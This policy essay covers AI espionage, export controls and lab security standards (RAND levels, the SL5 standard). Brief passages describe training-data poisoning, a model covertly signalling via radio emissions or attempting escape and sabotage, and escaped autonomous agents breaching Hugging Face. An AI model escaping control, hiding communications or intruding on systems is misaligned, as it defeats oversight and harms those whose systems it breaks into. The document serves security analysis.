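The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reports that Chinese media had run glowing profiles of DeepSeek since its founding in 2023, covering its ambition to build human-level AI and the size of its new office. A specialist could learn much more from DeepSeek's own releases.

| Date | What appeared | What an outsider could learn |
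|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A paper on mathematical reasoning | The reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1 |
| May 2024 | V2, with weights and a technical report | Ways to run a large model very cheaply |
| August 2024 | A paper on High-Flyer's computing cluster | The group had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of R1, as a free chatbot | DeepSeek had a working reasoning model |
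| 26 December 2024 | V3, with weights and a technical report | DeepSeek could train a leading model on 2,048 chips, at a stated cost of about $5.6 million |

V2 and V3 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their weights for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, so it costs far less to train and run than a conventional model of the same size.

Much of the chip supply was also publicly known. High-Flyer bought its A100s before US export controls cut off sales to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the October 2022 controls. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner now runs, says in its newsletter *Worth Knowing* that it is entirely plausible that DeepSeek bought the H800s legally before Washington restricted them in October 2023.

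### Why officials were still surprised

Agencies can miss a development because they failed to collect the information or because nobody paid enough attention to it. In DeepSeek's case the second explanation fits better. When Nvidia's shares fell, V3's weights and its $5.6 million training cost had been public for a month, and the preview of R1 had been online for more than two months. Investors had strong financial reasons to follow these releases, but they either hadn't done so or hadn't understood what they meant.

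The Cipher Brief notes that nobody outside government can say how much US intelligence agencies knew, because most of their work is classified. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, but senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Analysts may have written a warning that their superiors didn't read, which would also be a failure of attention.

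The Cipher Brief suggests some reasons. The agencies devote most of their resources to traditional security threats, and their analysts must clear bureaucratic hurdles before talking to experts at American companies. Those experts could have helped, because private analysts such as the research firm SemiAnalysis had already written about DeepSeek several times.

Some of the clues look stronger in hindsight than they would have at the time. The Cipher Brief mentions that Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs, but many companies there could apply for that money. Flattering profiles were also weak evidence, since plenty of Chinese start-ups get them. V2 and the November preview were much stronger evidence, but only someone who understood the technology would have seen why.

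Officials also had a forecast from OpenAI that got the timing right but pointed them towards the wrong companies. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, said in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI put its lead over competitors at four to six months. OpenAI expected an American lab to catch up first, but by Mulligan's count DeepSeek did so in five months.

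The export controls probably contributed to that expectation. Officials who believed that China lacked the chips for a leading model had little reason to look closely at a small Chinese company. The CIA had trusted its uranium surveys in a similar way in 1949. The first public reactions were partly political. The White House press secretary said the Biden administration had "sat on its hands", though Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) noted that Biden had repeatedly restricted China's access to advanced chips.

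### What open weights show and leave out

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, foreign researchers can study the model's architecture directly. They can also train their own copy to stop refusing requests, then test it for hacking or weapons knowledge. No American lab gives Beijing comparable access to its best model.

A technical report lets analysts check some of a lab's claims. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported 2.79 million chip-hours. Dividing the operations by the chip time, in seconds, gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, around a third of an H800's peak speed in a standard number format. That is ordinary for a large training run, so the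 figures are at least consistent. But analysts can't tell from the weights how much text DeepSeek used, and a lab that wanted to mislead them could adjust several figures together.

The $5.6 million is also much less than DeepSeek spent. It is the cost of renting the chips for the final run at $2 an hour each, and DeepSeek's report says it excludes earlier research and experiments. Mok adds that it leaves out hardware and infrastructure. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800. Renting that many for a year at the same price would cost about $350 million. Someone who takes the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's whole budget will badly underestimate how much a lab needs to compete.

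The weights also can't show where the chips came from. SemiAnalysis thinks half of the 20,000 are H100s, which China could never legally import. CSET says DeepSeek could only have gotten those through smuggling. In June 2025 a senior US official, whom Reuters did not name, alleged that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips and was helping China's military and intelligence services. The published models neither support nor contradict this allegation, which is summarized in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*.

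An open release also reveals little about what the lab will do next. American labs tend to publish evidence of their progress, such as Anthropic's automation index, while hiding their methods, and Chinese labs have done nearly the opposite. A US analyst could therefore know how V3 works and still not know whether DeepSeek had a much better model in testing.

### How long OpenAI kept the idea to itself

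OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and showed that the model did better the longer it reasoned. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and the finished R1 a little more than four months after o1-preview.

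DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes how the company trained the model. The model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, and software checks each final answer. If two of eight attempts are right, those two score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right attempts and less likely to reason as it did in the wrong ones. In an experimental version, this training raised the score on an American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% without any human examples of good reasoning.

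DeepSeek had published the scoring method seven months before o1-preview. It learned from OpenAI that large-scale reinforcement learning would produce a strong reasoning model, which told it where to spend its effort. The paper also reports failed attempts at grading each step of the reasoning and at searching through branching lines of thought, two methods that outsiders had guessed might be behind o1. A lab with OpenAI's recipe would have had little reason to try them, though a lab that had stolen it could invent failed experiments as cover.

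Some of the best evidence of independent rediscovery comes from OpenAI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote after reading the paper that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation at about the same time, and both claims could be true. Google and Alibaba had also released reasoning models before the end of 2024, and Moonshot published similar results on the same day as R1.

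OpenAI had the idea before the release, so it had it to itself for more than four months. In November 2023 Reuters reported a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning at OpenAI, called Q*. If that was an early form of the work behind o1, OpenAI kept its advantage for about fourteen months, ten of them before the launch. Selling the product probably did more to end that advantage than any leak did.

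Other ideas may take longer to copy. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, so any lab with a good base model could afford to experiment. A method that needed a hundred thousand new chips would spread more slowly, even if everyone knew it worked.

### The gap in 2026

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). At the start of the year, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, the lag of open models is now largely the lag of Chinese models.

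These estimates compare released models. If *R* is the gap between releases, *u* the time an American lab holds a finished model before releasing it, and *c* the same for a Chinese lab, the gap between the finished models is *R* + *u* − *c*. With a seven-month gap between releases, the finished models are ten months apart if the American lab waits four months and the Chinese lab one, and four months apart if those waits are swapped. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they haven't shown anyone, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence of a particular model, but no public information rules one out.

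A seven-month lag doesn't show theft, though it is short enough to make people suspect it. A follower has an easier task than the leader because it knows what works, can read a large published literature, and can wait for costs to fall. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, a lab that starts seven months later needs only about 55% as much for the same result, provided it has kept up with the improvements. American labs also catch up with one another within months, and few people conclude from this that they are spying. Evidence of theft would have to be more specific, such as an unpublished design choice or mistake that appears in both models.

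### Which country's labs are harder to spy on

Jason Ross Arnold, an American political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that infiltrating Chinese AI labs is "probably much more difficult" than infiltrating Western ones. He says even the biggest American labs have lax security, while the Chinese state can watch its own citizens and organisations with few legal limits. Leading Chinese firms also have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks. Arnold grants that open models provide transparency, but he thinks the United States and its allies are at a serious disadvantage overall.

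Arnold's argument is strongest for human spies. An American company can't stop a researcher from attending a conference in Beijing, but the Chinese government can decide whether an Alibaba researcher may attend one in San Francisco. The public cases also support his argument, since they include several leaks from American companies and no known American agent inside a Chinese lab, though a successful American operation would be secret.

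His reasons apply less to hacking. A firm's duty to help the state doesn't make its servers safer, and reporting to officials may put copies of its secrets on more computers. Chinese developers also expose information by accident, as their copying campaigns showed. By late September, China's internet regulator was checking Moonshot and DeepSeek over suspicions that they had passed users' requests to Claude, according to a Gizmodo story cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

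Outsiders can also learn about China's data centres. According to The Washington Times, a June 2025 report by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, lists the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres, along with the main organisations behind them.

China therefore probably has the advantage in recruiting insiders, while the United States has until now had the better view of its rival's finished models and methods. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will have a clear idea of each other's progress in AI. R1 supports that doubt, even though DeepSeek made its progress easier to follow by publishing nearly everything.

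### China's moves towards secrecy

Beijing has begun to restrict foreign travel by its AI researchers. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from doing so. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that some leading staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Previously, some engineers only had to report their plans. Officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank, and it is unclear how many the rules cover.

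China extended the restrictions in September to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to a further Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. A researcher whose family stays in China is less likely to defect. The rules should also reduce casual conversations with foreigners, in which people can share insights without intending to spy. But they may also lead ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before officials notice them.

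Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of six AI technologies and requiring a licence to export another 17.

The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains the proposed thresholds in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A model's core technology would need a licence if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or if it met a standard for world-leading performance. The core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and training methods, which Chinese labs have been giving away.

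V3 is far below the first two thresholds, with a thirtieth of the operations and a third of the parameters. The third threshold could matter more for what the United States can learn about Chinese models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes it as a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A cheap, efficient model that surprised Washington as R1 did could well need a licence because of its ranking alone. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already reach the parameter threshold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, and Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters.

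The draft has large exceptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source development, so companies could go ahead with exports once they had registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. It said the controls would prevent misuse, such as using AI to write malicious code for attacks on infrastructure. That is a real concern, but controls on architectures and training methods would also protect China's commercial lead over other countries.

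A temporary requirement to register such exports, including licensing weights for use abroad, took effect on the day of the announcement. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases. Beijing was therefore still allowing such releases a week into the new system. The scope of the final rules was still unsettled on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

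Chinese companies have a strong commercial reason to keep publishing, because free weights attract foreign developers who might otherwise choose an American model. They will probably continue to release most of their models. But Chinese officials now learn of releases in advance and, if the draft becomes law, could delay or refuse a licence for the few models that the US government would most like to examine. American researchers could still query such a model through its API to learn what it can do, but they could no longer study how it works.

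## Protecting model weights: the Security Level 5 standard

Most American labs already keep the weights of their best models private, while China is only starting to restrict the release of model weights. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by scientists from many countries, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted it online. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both models leaked through outsiders who already had copies, so nobody had to break into either company.

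An October 2026 break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, came closer to weight theft. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials, and it initially said it had detected no unauthorized access to customers' models. On 9 November it disclosed that intruders had reached some customers' incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) calls them "partially created" models and links them to this first break-in. It is unclear whether the intruders reached models saved partway through training, which still run, or files with pieces missing, which may not.

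On 24 October intruders got in again through a cloud provider and reached more customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first attack on a well-known criminal group seeking money. Fireworks connects its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Such criminals have little use for half-finished weights, so the intruders may have found them by chance. The episode shows that outsiders can reach private weights at a hosting company, but not that anyone has taken a frontier lab's best model.

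A lab that keeps its weights on another company's machines depends on that company's security as well as its own. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers from the security firm Wiz got into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core and reached customers' private models, datasets and code. All three companies fixed the flaws.

### Why a large file is easier to guard than an idea

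RAND concentrated on weights partly because it thought they were easier to protect than a lab's other secrets. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so a lab doesn't fully control it. But hardly anyone needs to read all the weights. Most staff need only the model's answers, so the lab can limit them to software that returns answers and prevents them from copying the weights.

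Weights also take up far more space than a lab's other secrets. Suppose Larch-4's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and a spy wants to send them out over Larch's network. The table compares this with sending an algorithmic insight that fits in a 150-character sentence, or 1,200 bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the weights | Time to send the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | About a millionth of a second |
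| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | About a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | About a thousandth of a second |

At the lowest limit, the spy would have to go unnoticed for six months while the model lost value. Compressing the weights from 16 bits each to 4 would cut the transfer to 46 days but somewhat reduce the model's quality. The spy would first have to run compression software on the machines that hold the weights, and Larch can make that difficult too.

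Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a lab can't secure them in one place. RAND has drawn up separate insight security levels.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Slowing down outgoing data doesn't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive. The 2024 RAND study lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the study's lead author, sorts these methods into nine categories.

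| Category | An example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Using a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | Using a backdoor that someone hid in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a second, poorly protected copy of the weights |
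| AI-specific attacks | Planting malicious code in machine-learning software |
| Indirect access to data or networks | Picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off |
| Physical access | Breaking into the building, with weapons if necessary |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with equipment before the lab receives it |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

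RAND included most of these attacks because it found evidence that someone had used them successfully. It added some newer ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few for which several experts said secret real-world cases existed. The experts then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, though most commented on only a minority of the attacks. The published scores are rough averages of their estimates.

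A lab can get most of the way to SL1 by using strong logins and updating software promptly, because amateurs rely mostly on weak passwords and known, unpatched flaws. SL2 takes more systematic monitoring and testing.

SL3 is a bigger step because it has to protect the weights from insiders. The lab has to keep the weights on a few closely watched systems, restrict who can reach them, and give staff interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. An SL4 lab has to allow for zero-days and supplies that have been tampered with, so it assumes that some of its software and equipment will fail, and it protects the weights even while chips are using them. An SL5 lab has to cut the weights off from the outside world almost completely.

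### What the SL5 standard requires

RAND's measures were preliminary. A non-profit called the SL5 Task Force is now turning the highest level into a detailed standard, and published version 0.1 in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in ten families, which add to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It starts with the measures that take years to prepare and leaves most of the others for later versions.

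The task force has a technical group of about a hundred people, including government specialists and security engineers from frontier labs. The document thanks Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, among others, though that doesn't mean they endorse it. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

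Suppose Larch protects its next model, Larch-5, this way. It puts the weights in what the standard calls a weight enclave, a group of machines in a single building that run as little software as possible. The enclave sits inside a larger SL5 network, which can connect several Larch sites but has no connection to the internet. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Because the limit is in the hardware, it should hold even if a spy has taken over the software unnoticed.

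The machines in the enclave run only code that has passed tests and received a cryptographic signature, so a Larch researcher who wants to try a new training method can't type commands in directly. If Larch-5 proposes experiments, they run in restricted environments elsewhere on the SL5 network. The researcher can get results out quickly only if they are small, so Larch might remove the model's reasoning or send a summary.

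The boundary limit makes it especially hard to train a model across several sites. Two enclaves can't have a direct network link, and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted disks. In ordinary distributed training, machines exchange their updates to the weights very often, and one full set of updates can be about as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of disks a day, but they call this speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

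### Buildings, chips and staff

Every machine with access to the SL5 network must be in a "Red Zone", which follows US government rules for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken soundproof barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. The rules forbid phones and other wireless devices, cameras and microphones. An OpenAI employee allegedly hid a recorder in an executive meeting room. These rules would cover such a room if staff discussed protected work there.

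The racks inside an enclave also need metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power, because a spy might otherwise reconstruct data from the signals computers give off. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might learn to vary those signals to communicate secretly. They regard a model that tries to escape or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat, though this version of the standard has no measures designed specifically for such a model.

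Today's AI chips don't yet meet SL5. A separate main processor normally controls an AI chip, so an attacker who takes over that processor may be able to read the chip's memory. Under the standard, the AI chip should block such access itself, encrypt everything it sends to other chips and prove that it is running authorized software. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection still depends on the main processor, and commercial chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. A 2024 research design for Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei makes, comes closer to meeting the standard.

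Even a chip that runs only approved operations can leak data if an attacker combines those operations in an unexpected way. Engineers could have the chip check the whole sequence, or merge many small operations into a few that they have verified. Merging operations doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the lab's software more complicated.

Larch would also have to sort its staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. All staff would fill in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and Larch would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. From the third level up, they would have to report foreign contacts. Only people at the highest level could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Important operations on the weights would need two people's approval, so that a spy like Klaus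 Fuchs couldn't copy them alone.

The two-person rule can't stop either person from remembering what they learn. Thiergart and colleagues also admit that a company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor them.

Labs also need outside data to train models, and a spy could plant text in it that gives a model a hidden weakness. The standard therefore requires Larch to hold all outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review suspicious items. According to the standard, however, the best available screening doesn't work against sophisticated attackers.

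Much of this takes years to arrange. A lab can add shielding to a finished data centre only at great expense, if at all, and chip makers have to settle security features before they send a design to the factory. Larch would therefore have to place its orders well before it knew whether Larch-5 would be dangerous enough to need SL5.

### Where the labs stand

In their safety frameworks, labs describe the security measures they plan to use for models with different capabilities. Nevo criticized two of the frameworks in force in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, a level that would not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's framework contained no concrete security benchmarks, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies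 can revise their frameworks, so Nevo's criticism may not apply to the current versions.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of its most capable models, including limits on outgoing data, but said the protection wasn't meant to stop state-backed attackers or sophisticated insiders. It conceded much the same in its August 2026 risk report. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking secure, these admissions are more credible than claims of strong security would be.

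Outsiders have to estimate how well the labs carry out their plans. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force, said she thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She based this on her dealings with the companies, not on formal audits.

If the Financial Times' later report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below is right, they have gained at most about one level in a year and a half. The two estimates come from different people who may not have used the same tests, so the labs could have improved more than this suggests. They would still need to gain the two hardest levels by 2028 or 2029.

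### Cost and lost speed

Nevo's plan includes full-scale SL5 data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND defines a state's top-priority operation as one with a budget of up to $1 billion, so the defender may have to spend many times more than any one attacker.

Nevo argues that companies won't pay for this level of security on their own because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that didn't.

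Slower research may be a greater obstacle to SL5 than its price. Suppose SL5 slowed Larch's research by 10%, so that a year's work took about 13.3 months. If Larch was seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals, it would lose about 1.3 months of that lead. SL5 would still protect the lead on balance if it cut the chance of losing all seven months to theft by more than about 19 percentage points (1.3 divided by 7). A theft of weights alone probably wouldn't erase Larch's whole lead, so the reduction would have to be larger.

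The US government might accept that bargain more readily than Larch would, because Larch also competes with American labs that are often only a month or two behind. Unless they all slow down together, the most careful lab could lose its lead to a less secure one, and a foreign spy could then steal from the new leader.

Thiergart said the extreme compartmentalization usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. She also doubted that labs could persuade their engineers to move to a remote, guarded site, and said many key technical staff were not US citizens. The 2026 standard addresses some of these problems by letting remote offices join the SL5 network and applying its strictest rules only to the enclaves. But the remote offices still need Red Zones, and researchers used to trying an idea within minutes would find their work slower.

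### Serving customers from behind a wall

The public can't use a model that is cut off from the internet. Thiergart's list of open questions in 2025 included whether inference could continue at all under SL5. The standard allows inference inside the lab but no publicly accessible systems on the SL5 network.

A tight limit on outgoing data is hard to reconcile with serving the public. A model that writes 30 tokens a second for one person, at about four characters a token, sends out roughly 960 bits a second. A thousand employees using it at once would need about 1 megabit a second. A million customers would need about 1 gigabit a second, which is enough to transmit Larch-4's weights in under five hours. If a spy could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic, the transfer would take 19 days.

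Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less once AI can automate research, because a lab will then earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That may eventually be true, but for now labs depend on income from sales. They will more likely compromise by selling weaker models from ordinary data centres and keeping only the strongest in Security Level 5 facilities.

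Under such an arrangement, rivals also couldn't query or distil the strongest model, and might not know it existed. Some strategists worry that this reduced visibility could provoke a rival into attacking.

### What only a government can provide

Thiergart thinks that labs could reach SL4 without much coordination, but that SL5 needs industry and government to work together. Some of the best equipment, including encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for secret traffic, is available only to governments and their contractors. Intelligence agencies also know how foreign spies operate and which people those spies have tried to recruit.

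The draft standard also lacks independent inspection. A lab's own security chief would certify that its buildings met the rules, and the task force asks whether this certification would mean much. A government inspector would have less reason to approve a half-finished Red Zone so that a training run could start on time.

Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year national programme. Government agencies would first build small secure sites that could run finished models but not train new ones. They would then build the full-scale data centres, which the government would own and private partners would help operate, as they do at the US national laboratories. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would try to break into important AI systems with methods that commercial testers can't use. Nevo also wants better background checks for AI staff, and cites the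 rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

Nevo recommends building these tools before deciding whether to use them, so that preparation needn't slow AI research. That is a sensible way to address the companies' reluctance, but somebody still has to order the buildings and chips now for a danger that might not appear when expected. In May 2025, Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one to two years and that the field was probably about three years late.

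OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and SL5 is designed mainly for a lab close to that point. Even if the task force meets its earliest date, the strongest defences may be ready at about the same time as the first models that need them. Building a few enclaves for internal use by 2029 looks achievable if labs and the government commit money soon, but moving an entire lab to SL5 by then looks unlikely.

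### AI finds the flaws and fixes them

AI can reduce the people, time and money an attack takes. If AI made hacking ten times cheaper, an operation at RAND's $10 million ceiling for OC4 would cost $1 million, which an OC3 group could afford. A lab at SL3 would then face more attackers it couldn't stop, even though its defences hadn't changed.

AI systems can already carry out cyberattacks. In May 2025, Thiergart told an audience that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system, which people had considered a high bar for a model. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end.

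Hugging Face also used AI for much of its work to detect and analyse the attack. OpenAI argues that models with strong hacking skills can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do and fix them at machine speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how fast each can act. An attacker can try a new tool the day it appears, while a company has to check that a fix doesn't break anything and then install it everywhere. Nevo notes that a leading lab's code can have billions of lines, so flaws are easy to miss. He wants the government's defence research agency to develop tools that rewrite vulnerable software automatically, and better ways to prove mathematically that a program does what it should.

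AI should help defenders most with small, stable systems. If an enclave runs only a little software, a lab can use AI to search all of it for flaws and fix them before bringing in the weights. It can't do the same for every supplier, office computer and old program, so AI may widen the security gap between a well-designed enclave and the rest of the company. Fixing software also doesn't stop leaks by a researcher whom a foreign agency has recruited or a visitor who overhears how the next model works.

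## Protecting know-how: RAND's levels for algorithmic insights

A lab can keep its model weights in a guarded building, but not what its researchers know. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published what they call the first systematic plan for protecting algorithmic insights. They propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each class of attacker on RAND's scale.

A lab adds these measures to its protection for weights, but it can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. A lab that thinks spies mainly want its weights might protect them at the fourth level and its insights only at ISL2.

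### How RAND built the levels

In May 2025 RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended and ten more contributed to remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for past thefts. Participants answered yes or no on whether each class of attacker could use each method of stealing an insight, and whether proposed defences would work. RAND combined the answers into five-point scores, then compared the attack and defence scores to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

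Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier study of weights. Most of the six new ones work because people can see, hear and remember an insight. A spy might watch or listen from outside the building, hide a device inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. A spy might also approach former employees, or draw a researcher out in a friendly technical conversation (intelligence officers call this elicitation). The remaining method is to plant training data that makes a model leak secrets later.

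The experts thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use several of the 44 methods, such as finding an exposed password, exploiting a badly configured system, tricking an employee or learning something from a former one. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes. Participants worried most about human intelligence, including staff who say too much at conferences and parties.

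The scores reflect what this group thought possible, not how often attacks happen. An attack that is easy for hobbyists can still be rare, because few of them want a training recipe. If 14 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, the result is 70%, but with so few people the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The experts also weren't a random sample. Three specialized in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, which may have affected what the group worried about. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them, so outside readers can't see where the experts disagreed.

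The main finding fits the public cases. Neither the intruder who learned OpenAI's research secrets by reading a staff forum nor Linwei Ding, who got Google's files out with a notes application, needed anything like a state's resources.

### What makes an insight hard to protect

RAND describes insights using six properties. The table applies them to two of Larch's secrets: a one-sentence rule for choosing training data and a large software pipeline for training models.

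| Property | The rule for choosing data | The training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence, which anyone can memorize | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access: who needs it for their work | A small data team | Hundreds of engineers, who each work on parts of it |
| Medium: where it exists | Memories, chat messages, whiteboards | Code repositories, laptops, manuals |
| Observability: what outsiders can detect | Almost nothing | Very little, though published training times give hints |
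| Transferability: how widely it works | Almost any language model | Mainly Larch's own chips and software |
| Shelf life: how long it stays valuable | Until rivals find it or something better | Perhaps years as a whole, though parts of it date quickly |

Larch can limit knowledge of the rule to a few people but can't stop them from remembering it. It has to let many people use the pipeline, but stealing it requires copying files, which monitoring software may detect. The pipeline can also leak in pieces, because an engineer who leaves without any code still remembers why the team built it that way and which designs failed.

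Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. They give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. It changed the whole field, but someone could have revealed it in a conversation at a party.

Even a single measurement can be valuable. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. A German physicist soon got the same measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against. The German project gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb. That is probably too strong, because the project also had far less money and labour than the American one, but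 the secrecy clearly hindered it.

### What a stolen insight is worth

Suppose a rival steals an insight that cuts the compute it needs for a given result to a third. One way to value the theft is to estimate how long the rival's normal research would have taken to achieve the same saving. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, an insight that improves it by a factor of *k* (here, 3) saves ln *k* / ln *r* years.

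| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time saved by a threefold insight | Time saved by a twofold insight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 7.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 16 times | 4.8 months | 3 months |

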